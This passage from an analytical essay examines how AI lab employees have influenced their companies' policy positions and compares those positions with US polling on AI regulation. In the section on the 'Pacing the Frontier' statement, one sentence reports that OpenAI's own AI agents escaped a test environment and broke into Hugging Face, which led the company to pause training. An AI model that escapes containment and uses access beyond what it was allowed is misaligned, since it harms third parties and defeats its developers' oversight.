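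Google removed the pledge's passages on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika said that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. By then Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It had also laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, which must have made the remaining staff less confident that they could pressure management.

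Military work became an issue again in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse such uses. Within days OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said kept the same limits. After heavy criticism, it added clearer wording against domestic surveillance. The staff letter may have contributed, but OpenAI was also losing customers over the deal, and Altman had already said he shared Anthropic's limits.

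In April hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon anyway. In 2018 a letter with more signatures, along with resignations, had been enough to end a contract.

All these disputes were about what the companies sell and to whom. Engineers have direct leverage over a contract because the work can't go ahead without some of them, and outsiders can usually find out whether the company signed. A lobbying position needs only a few policy staff, and executives can change it privately. Google's 2018 principles applied only to Google. They didn't commit the company to asking Congress for limits on military AI, and the Maven letter hadn't asked for that.

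### Letters about safety and the law

In June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticizing them over safety, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

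OpenAI had already made the first change the letter asked for before it came out, so the letter was not the cause. In May, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreement. Former employees deserve much of the credit, since some had refused to sign and talked about it.

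The signers' other requests did better with legislators. California's SB 53 protects lab employees who report catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315 has stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So workers can sometimes get a rule without first persuading their employers to support it.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Governor Newsom to approve SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, and none of them changed its position. Newsom vetoed it later that month.

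This is the clearest case of staff publicly asking for a law that their employers were lobbying against, and the staff lost. But it is a harsh test of whether workers can change what companies ask for. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the companies had nothing left to negotiate, and the signers were spread across five companies and included former employees. They were trying to offset their employers' lobbying of the governor, and there is little sign that they expected to change it.

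### OpenAI and the Illinois bills

OpenAI's change of position in Illinois in 2026 looks more like a win for its employees. The order of events matters:

- **February.** SB 3261, the bill that later became SB 315, went before the Illinois legislature.
- **April.** OpenAI testified for a different bill, SB 3444, which would have protected AI companies from liability for catastrophes if they met basic transparency requirements. Anthropic backed SB 3261.
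- **Mid-May.** OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection in SB 3444, and endorsed SB 315.
- **Some time in May.** Employees challenged Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at what one of them called a tense meeting.
- **Late May.** The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously.
- **1 June.** OpenAI published its statement distancing itself from Leading the Future.

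There was no public letter. Most of what outsiders know about the staff's role comes from one employee, who told Transformer that colleagues had complained to the global affairs team about OpenAI's links to Leading the Future and some of OpenAI's own policy actions. Transformer reports that employees had expressed disappointment over SB 3444 before OpenAI dropped it. The meeting with Lehane could have taken place at any time in May, so it may have come after the change, and the employee described it as mainly about the super PAC.

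OpenAI doesn't accept that it changed its mind. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Senate that the company had supported SB 3444 because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She testified that the company had been "silent" on the bill's liability protection and that some people had mistaken this for support. This is hard to believe, because the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, and the liability protection was its most valuable provision for an AI company.

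OpenAI had enough reason to switch without pressure from its employees. Fortune (2026) reported in April that experts thought SB 3444 unlikely to pass, because Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI and the bill was weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time". By May, OpenAI was attracting criticism for a bill that would probably fail, while its main rival was getting credit for the better one.

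SB 315 also suited the company in some ways. It applies only to the largest developers. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they didn't expect compliance to be burdensome. The law uses the same definitions and thresholds as California's and New York's, and it stops Illinois cities from making their own AI rules. A company that wants one national standard could get something close to it if enough states copy each other's laws.

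Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism". *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) treats the choice between state and federal law as the real dispute. Endorsing a state bill can be part of a plan to shape the federal one.

Still, OpenAI went further than any of these reasons required. It could have quietly dropped SB 3444 and taken no position on SB 315. Instead it supported compulsory outside audits, which industry opposition had removed from New York's RAISE Act. Transformer believed this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed them in a state bill. Many of its safety researchers would have welcomed that. The change has lasted. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted.

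The complaints probably made OpenAI's policy team more willing to switch, and may have helped determine how far it went. But a company that cared only about its reputation and uniform rules could have done the same, and one employee's account of a meeting isn't enough to rule that out.

There is better evidence that the staff influenced the June statement. They had asked OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, and it did so soon afterwards. Drawing on internal Slack messages, Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees on the day it came out. One researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show it to people who work in Congress.

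Ten days later, Greg Brockman told employees that he had no plans to give the super PAC more money. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Some of the protesters fund Guardrails Alliance, so it has an interest in this explanation. Brockman's second gift was already overdue by the May meeting, which suggests that he may have had doubts before then. But his message mentioned the distraction for "people here", and he sent it to the people who had complained. Executives rarely come so close to naming staff discontent as the reason for a political decision, although the money was Brockman's own and the decision didn't change OpenAI's position on any law.

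### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest employee campaign on AI policy, "Pacing the Frontier", began on 28 July 2026. Its signers asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. They argued that companies and countries might need more time if AI systems began to speed up AI research, and that competition prevents any one of them from slowing down alone.

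By the end of the day 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list. The number reached 1,324 within a few days, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signers included researchers, but also a recruiter and a few salespeople at Anthropic, whose roles rarely appear in other evidence about lab employees.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask that compares the number of signers on the evening of the launch with each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

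| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn gives only a rough count of employees, and some people may not have seen the statement on the first day. But even at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, nine in ten employees had not, so the statement can't show what most lab staff want. Mowshowitz thought support was much stronger among the best-known researchers, who are also the hardest to replace.

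OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement by the next day. That timing suggests the staff hadn't needed to change their executives' minds.

On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, the first frontier lab to do so, according to Axios. The following week Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. Then on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. A week later Pachocki signed the statement as an employee, having asked for much the same thing as an executive in June.

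Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. This raises the possibility, suggested by Hertel-Fernandez's research, that a company was using its workers to support its own lobbying. Two facts count against the strongest version of that idea. Only about 3% of OpenAI's staff signed, which would be a poor result for a company trying to mobilise its workers. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode has been one of the labs' more persistent critics, and its general counsel had attacked both OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying.

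More likely, the organisers, some employees and some executives already agreed and settled on wording they could all accept, which may have weakened the request. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, accused the signers of "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that they had been careful, but thought they had said about as much as they could without losing signatures.

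The signers' individual comments show that people with very different views accepted the same wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause.

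So a lab could endorse the statement without taking a side on the questions that would cost it money, such as who decides when to slow down and whether the limits would be compulsory. A better test of the employees' influence is whether their companies later asked for something stricter, and both did. Lehane requested mandatory national requirements six weeks later. In December, Dario Amodei promised to support a compulsory waiting period, which is much closer to what Gao wanted.

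The statement may have contributed to these later requests, since it made it easier for executives to present a slowdown as the view of the people building the technology. But in the same months, more security incidents came to light and the Democrats won Congress. Amodei had signed the statement himself, and his December post was a reply to a critic of the company's lobbying.

### What dissent can cost

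Nearly a quarter of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day did so anonymously, even though some of the most senior people at their companies had signed by name. Some may have been worried about visas or online harassment rather than their employers. But some employees evidently thought that even an opinion that senior colleagues had publicly endorsed could cause them trouble.

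Employees had more reason to worry after 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were a response to safety concerns or to anyone speaking out.

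The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three worried that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

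Neither account says the dispute was about lobbying. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" is very unlikely to be the reason Wang was dismissed, since more than 300 colleagues, including the chief scientist, also signed it. The two accounts may not conflict on the basic facts, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing what they sincerely see as their job. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge whether the dismissal was fair.

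In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future models, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the document was a harmless planning paper he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that managers were already unhappy with him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI disputes his account.

Whichever side was right, cases like these can also discourage criticism of the company's lobbying. An employee who wants to challenge its position on a bill may need to discuss internal documents with a reporter, legislator or advocacy group, and will have seen colleagues lose their jobs in disputes over sharing information with outsiders. A researcher with offers from other labs can take that risk more easily than a junior member of the policy team, who is more likely to know what the company is asking for.

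The law protects some kinds of dissent better than others. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which should cover donations to a candidate the company's president is trying to defeat. The new state laws on frontier models protect people who report serious risks, but an objection to the company's position on an audit bill wouldn't normally count as such a report. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco who gives $5,000 to Guardrails Alliance therefore has much stronger legal protection than one who leaks a draft of the company's letter to a senator.

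## How far are company positions from public opinion?

Most Americans think the government regulates AI too little. A company can agree in general and still oppose every bill that would increase regulation, so any comparison of company positions with public opinion has to look at specific rules. It also has to consider who paid for each poll, because several of the pollsters' clients lobby on AI.

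### What the public and the experts think

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center put the same questions to both groups. The centre is non-partisan and takes no positions on policy. In August 2024 they surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel that the centre recruits by writing to random home addresses, so nearly everyone has a chance of being selected. Only about 3% of the people originally invited took this survey, but the researchers weighted the answers to match the population on age, education, party and other characteristics.

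Experts were harder to sample because nobody keeps a list of them. The researchers collected the names of people who had presented or published work at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading research conference, to business events such as the AI in Finance Summit in New York. The researchers identified 8,377 people who appeared to live in the United States and found email addresses for 7,933. By the end of October, 1,013 had completed the survey, a response rate of 12%. The researchers had no reliable figures on the make-up of the profession, so they couldn't weight the answers, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

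| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that government won't go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | 56% | about 60% |
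| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public differ widely on whether AI will do good, but their views on regulation are similar. Experts' optimism about AI is therefore poor evidence for light rules, since many of those experts worry that the rules will be too light. However, the regulation question didn't mention a specific rule, and 21% of the experts weren't sure how to answer it.

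Experts at universities and companies disagreed most about whether companies would develop AI responsibly. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 39% of company experts. The two groups were closer on government (56% and 48% had little or no confidence in it) and on whether AI would be good for the country (55% and 63% thought it would).

People inside companies may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, and people who distrust companies are probably less willing to work for them. Even so, almost four in ten company experts doubted that companies would behave responsibly. One said in a follow-up interview that responsibility didn't carry enough weight in decisions about what to release and how quickly. These experts worked for many kinds of businesses, so the split doesn't show what staff at the frontier labs think.

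### Opinion in 2026

Public opinion of AI was no more favorable by 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. The earlier survey asked about AI's effect on the United States, so the two can't be compared exactly. In the 2026 survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

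In June, 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since, but among adults under 30 it has risen from 39% to 55% in two years. The share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

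People's confidence in regulators seems to depend partly on who runs the government. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) asked 1,800 registered voters about the Trump administration by name in December 2025, and 55% had little or no trust in it to regulate AI in a way that protected the public. Companies that complain about officials' lack of expertise therefore have public support for their doubts about regulators, but many Americans still want more regulation.

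### How much regulation people want

The size of the majority for regulation depends on the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of a random panel of 1,320 adults, run by the University of Pennsylvania's polling centre. About 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough and 13% thought it was. Quinnipiac didn't offer "too much" or "about the right amount" as answers, which probably explains some of the difference.

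A Vanderbilt University poll found less support in February, with 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in favour of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. Annenberg found the opposite party gap, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thinking the government had done too little. The two questions needn't produce the same pattern, because someone can want AI regulated and be satisfied with existing regulation.

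In May Fox News asked registered voters what AI regulation should prioritize, and 80% chose protecting the public interest while 19% chose promoting innovation. More than three-quarters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation. But 54% also wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility, and 51% wanted the same of the federal government. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found a similar mix of views. In its April survey, 57% wanted AI significantly regulated, yet 43% thought companies should be primarily responsible for its safety, while 28% chose the government and 26% an independent body.

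A company that prefers voluntary standards could cite both results. But "responsible" can mean that companies should set the rules or that they should answer for any harm. The AI Policy Institute asked voters a clearer question, whether government or companies should lead on safety standards, and they preferred government by 62% to 24%.

### Choosing between two options

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, built most of its June poll around choices between two policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 78% of 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards, 8% preferred no regulation and 14% weren't sure. The option for standards mentioned preventing AI from evading human control or being used to make bioweapons, while the option for no regulation put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

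Few companies ask for no regulation at all, so this question doesn't describe the real dispute well. The margin narrowed when the alternatives were closer to what companies ask for. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. When the institute asked separately about federal national-security testing, 59% were in favour and 23% against. These are still large majorities, and they are better to cite than the 78%.

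The institute's poll also shows that some opposition to building AI is opposition to building it without conditions. Given a choice between banning data centres from their area and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the data centres came with safety requirements and protections for workers, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centres.

The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people join voluntarily, and weighted them by age, education, race, gender and 2024 vote. Its results for young people look doubtful. Only 41% of likely voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. McClain and Park's survey the same month found much closer figures, 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of those over 65. The gap between the surveys may partly reflect differences between young voters and young people in general, and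 the neutral answer the institute offered, but a random sample is usually a safer guide.

### A poll from the industry

TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, surveyed 1,978 registered voters for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) in November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws. Asked to choose between a single national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", 71% chose the national policy and 29% the states. The polling company, Morning Consult, offered no "don't know" option on this question.

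Respondents then read a series of statements, nearly all in favour of national rules. One suggested that fragmented state rules would weaken America's ability to compete abroad, and another that such rules would make it harder for small companies to develop AI. One question did mention that some people think federal regulation is too slow. When respondents were asked to choose again, 75% picked the national policy, and TechNet put that higher figure in its headline.

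The association's press release also reports that 68% of voters agreed that state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. The question was about *national* security standards, and many people who think states should regulate AI would agree that national security is a federal job.

Polls like these are useful in lobbying. On the day TechNet's survey closed, the executive director of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, described "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach to AI" in the announcement of a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy (Newsio, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025).

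Opponents of pre-emption have polls too. At about the same time, the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* asked whether Congress should use a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI. It found 19% in support, 57% opposed and 24% unsure. The institute opposes pre-emption, and its question didn't mention any national rules that would replace the state ones. Some respondents may also have disliked the use of a military bill for an unrelated purpose. In May 2026 Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the big technology companies, polled likely voters in the home districts of Obernolte and Trahan, the two sponsors of the federal pre-emption draft.

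### What people think about pre-emption

Most of these results fit together, though they look contradictory. In spring 2026, Annenberg, which has no stake in the dispute, asked simply whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. About 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. Excluding those who weren't sure, about 78% chose the federal government, which is close to TechNet's result. TechNet was right that most people with a view prefer national rules.

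The AI Policy Institute also asked voters about timing. Half would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating. The institute concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. Opponents of state regulation could say just as accurately that 66% would accept an end to it, either now or when Congress acts.

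The public therefore seems closest to wanting federal rules first, with state laws giving way afterwards. That is roughly what Anthropic asked for in June 2026, when it urged Congress not to block state laws without a rigorous federal one. The largest companies reportedly lobbied in 2025 for something very different, a ten-year freeze on state laws with nothing to replace them. None of the questions settles the current argument over whether stricter state laws should survive a federal one. A voter who chose "until Congress acts" may not have considered a federal law weaker than their own state's.

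### The China argument

Companies often argue that strict rules would help China win a race for AI. How voters respond to this argument depends on how pollsters present it. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) found in December 2025 that about eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from April 2026, found that a majority supported stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

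Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to regulate strictly and possibly let a country like China take the lead. About 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% weren't sure. The cautious side was ahead in each poll, but its lead was much smaller when the question also described strict regulation as a risk.

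Americans disagree about which country is ahead in AI. In TechNet's poll, 48% thought the United States was leading and 25% thought China was. Seven months later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 12% thought the United States was ahead, 36% thought China was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. The surveys differ in population, wording and date, and events in between may have changed some minds, but a gap this large suggests that many people were guessing. In the Pew survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. Voters care about the race, but most don't accept it as a reason to avoid rules.

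### Where companies and the public conflict

The table sets the best available poll result beside what companies have asked for.

| Issue | Public opinion | Company positions | Is there a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety rules | 78% prefer them to no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | OpenAI and Anthropic ask for them; Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to punish harmful uses, not the building of models | With Andreessen Horowitz |
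| Review of models before release | 65% prefer required review, 22% voluntary (AI Policy Institute) | Anthropic supports mandatory testing; OpenAI backed a voluntary scheme in June 2026 and asked for mandatory requirements in September | Shrinking for these two labs |
| Blocking state laws before Congress acts | 16% would bar states from regulating (AI Policy Institute) | Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon reportedly lobbied for a ten-year freeze | Yes |
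| One national standard | 52% want the federal government to lead, 15% the states (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Most of the companies want one | Mostly no |
| Limits on AI exports to adversaries | 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in favour (AI Policy Institute) | Anthropic wants tight controls on chips; Nvidia opposes tighter ones | With Nvidia |
| New data centres nearby | 61% opposed, 14% in favour (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | The companies need them, and OpenAI and Anthropic belong to a trade association that lobbies for the industry | Yes |

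Company positions conflict most clearly with public opinion on state laws, chip exports and data centres. In each case, a company has asked for something specific, or paid others to ask for it, that most of the public seems to oppose. Nvidia's conflict is the simplest, because its position on chip exports follows directly from its sales. Data centres are the most awkward issue for Anthropic and OpenAI, which present themselves as the responsible labs but need the buildings as much as Meta does.

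People can agree on mandatory rules and still disagree about what those rules should require. CNBC quotes Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future calling for a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". A voter who wants strict audits and an investor who wants almost no rules could both agree with that. Similarly, 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but the question didn't mention who would control the switch or what they would have to prove. Anthropic's leaked draft would have let the government block a dangerous model after persuading a court, while its critics wanted officials to be able to act first. The 86% result doesn't show which of these the public prefers.

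The widest gap may be over building AI smarter than humans, which companies seldom have to lobby for. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build such AI until they can show that they can control it. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which probably inflates this figure, as it does the agreement in TechNet's survey. Several labs are trying to build such AI anyway, while asking Congress for rules on testing and disclosure. The compulsory waiting period that Amodei has promised to support is one of the few company positions that come close to what most respondents endorsed.

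On many of the issues companies lobby about, there is no public opinion to compare their positions with. Hardly anyone outside the industry has a view on whether a developer should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, or whether an auditor should register with the Commerce Department, although such details can decide how strict a law is.

### Legislators, their staff and business leaders

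There is much less evidence on how other powerful people view AI regulation. The best evidence on legislators is their votes. In the summer of 2025 the Senate rejected the ten-year freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, so nearly every senator ended up siding with the public against what the biggest companies reportedly wanted.

The attempts continued. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders twice failed to put pre-emption into bills that Congress had to pass. President Trump then signed the order against state laws, and Andreessen Horowitz quickly published a proposal for Congress. A majority that votes down pre-emption once may have to do so again every few months, because lobbyists are paid to keep trying.

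Congressional staff may not know what the majority wants. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior staff to estimate their constituents' opinions on issues such as gun control and the minimum wage. They were often badly wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were further off. The study predates the AI debate, but staff depend heavily on companies for technical knowledge about AI. A lobbyist who explains how a model works can also bring a poll showing that 75% of voters want a single national policy.

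There is little evidence on business leaders' views beyond the 2017 survey of technology founders, who were more hostile to regulation than the public. Researchers in firms were more likely than other researchers to think the public worries too much about AI. If executives at AI companies think so too, they may see opposing a popular law as correcting a mistake.

### Does a gap mean companies override the public?

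Companies' preferences would seem to count for more than the public's if companies kept getting what they asked for when the public wanted something else. The results so far are mixed. Three states have passed laws on frontier models, two of them only after weakening the original proposals. Congress has passed neither strong rules nor a ban on state rules, but divided parties and a slow legislature could have produced that outcome in Congress without any lobbying.

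Political scientists have studied the general question with much larger samples. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy. After accounting for the preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups, they found that the average citizen's opinion had almost no effect on the outcome. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time.

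Researchers disagree about how far the public loses even with nearly two thousand cases to study, and nobody can estimate it from a handful of AI bills. A gap between a company's position and public opinion shows that the company is asking for something unpopular. Only the history of a particular bill can show whether the request made a difference.

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote, may help explain when companies win. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way on technical subjects that most voters ignore, and loses that advantage when the public starts paying attention. In a survey Harbath described in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters said it was essential or important that presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and jobs. But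 almost any serious subject would score well on that question, because it doesn't ask people to weigh AI against issues such as the cost of living.

AI hasn't become a normal party issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than President Trump. The share who thought she would have made no difference was largest for AI regulation, at 24%. A legislator who votes against the public on AI therefore risks less than one who does so on immigration.

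Data centres are the exception, and they support Culpepper's argument. People can see them and worry about their effect on electricity bills, and opposition to building them nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months. That opposition seems to have helped the Democrats in November's elections. Low salience explains how companies could prevail over public opinion, but it doesn't show that the public doesn't care about the result.

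Some opinions on AI are also weakly held. In Quinnipiac's poll, 34% of adults said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% said "hardly anything". People's views on how fast AI is moving also don't always match how they feel about its future. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% of people thought AI was moving too fast, yet 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic.

The basic wish for more regulation looks firmer than that. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in spring and summer and found no significant change in the share who thought the government had done too little. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that people found some merit in the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five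 domestic proposals put to them. Even TechNet's series of friendly statements moved only 4% of its respondents.

Companies can also argue that voters would think differently if they knew more, and there is a little support for this. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who are more familiar with AI care more about American leadership in it. However, knowledge doesn't seem to make people relaxed about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The experts in McClain and colleagues' survey were far more hopeful than the public but nearly as worried about weak regulation.

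Expertise is more useful for answering questions of fact, such as whether a proposed test would catch a dangerous model, than for deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for faster progress. An expert who owns shares in the company also isn't a neutral judge of that tradeoff.

### Should companies follow public opinion at all?

The economist Milton Friedman would have considered the gap between company positions and public opinion irrelevant. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), he argued that managers work for the owners, and that managers who spend the owners' money on social causes are in effect taxing them without having been elected. On this view, voters already have representatives in Congress, and a company that argues for its own interests gives those representatives information they would otherwise lack. People don't expect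 trade unions or songwriters' associations to base their positions on national polls either.

But Friedman's condition was that a business should stay within the rules of the game. Lobbying is an attempt to change those rules, so his argument doesn't clearly cover it. The comparison with a union is also weaker than it looks, because AI companies have far more money for lobbying than unions do and often hold the only evidence about what their models can do.

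Following the polls would also have drawbacks. Polls provide little guidance on details such as the wording of an audit clause, and a company that followed them would have to change its position whenever a pollster changed the question. It might also have to drop a safety measure that its own researchers thought necessary if voters lost interest in the subject. Asking for stricter rules than the public wants is also a departure from public opinion, though few of the labs' critics would complain about it.

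A more modest standard would let companies disagree with the public as long as they state their positions openly and describe public opinion accurately. TechNet's press release did not meet this standard because it dropped the word "national" from a question about national security standards. The companies that reportedly lobbied for the ten-year freeze did so mostly through others, which made it harder for voters to know that the companies disagreed with them.

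As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI's main business also have to weigh a public purpose against profit. That doesn't require them to follow public opinion, since a company may believe that something unpopular is good for people. For example, most Americans think AI is moving too quickly, while Anthropic has argued that its models have to stay near the frontier to influence how safely others build theirs. The law leaves that judgement to the directors, and the public has no part in choosing them.
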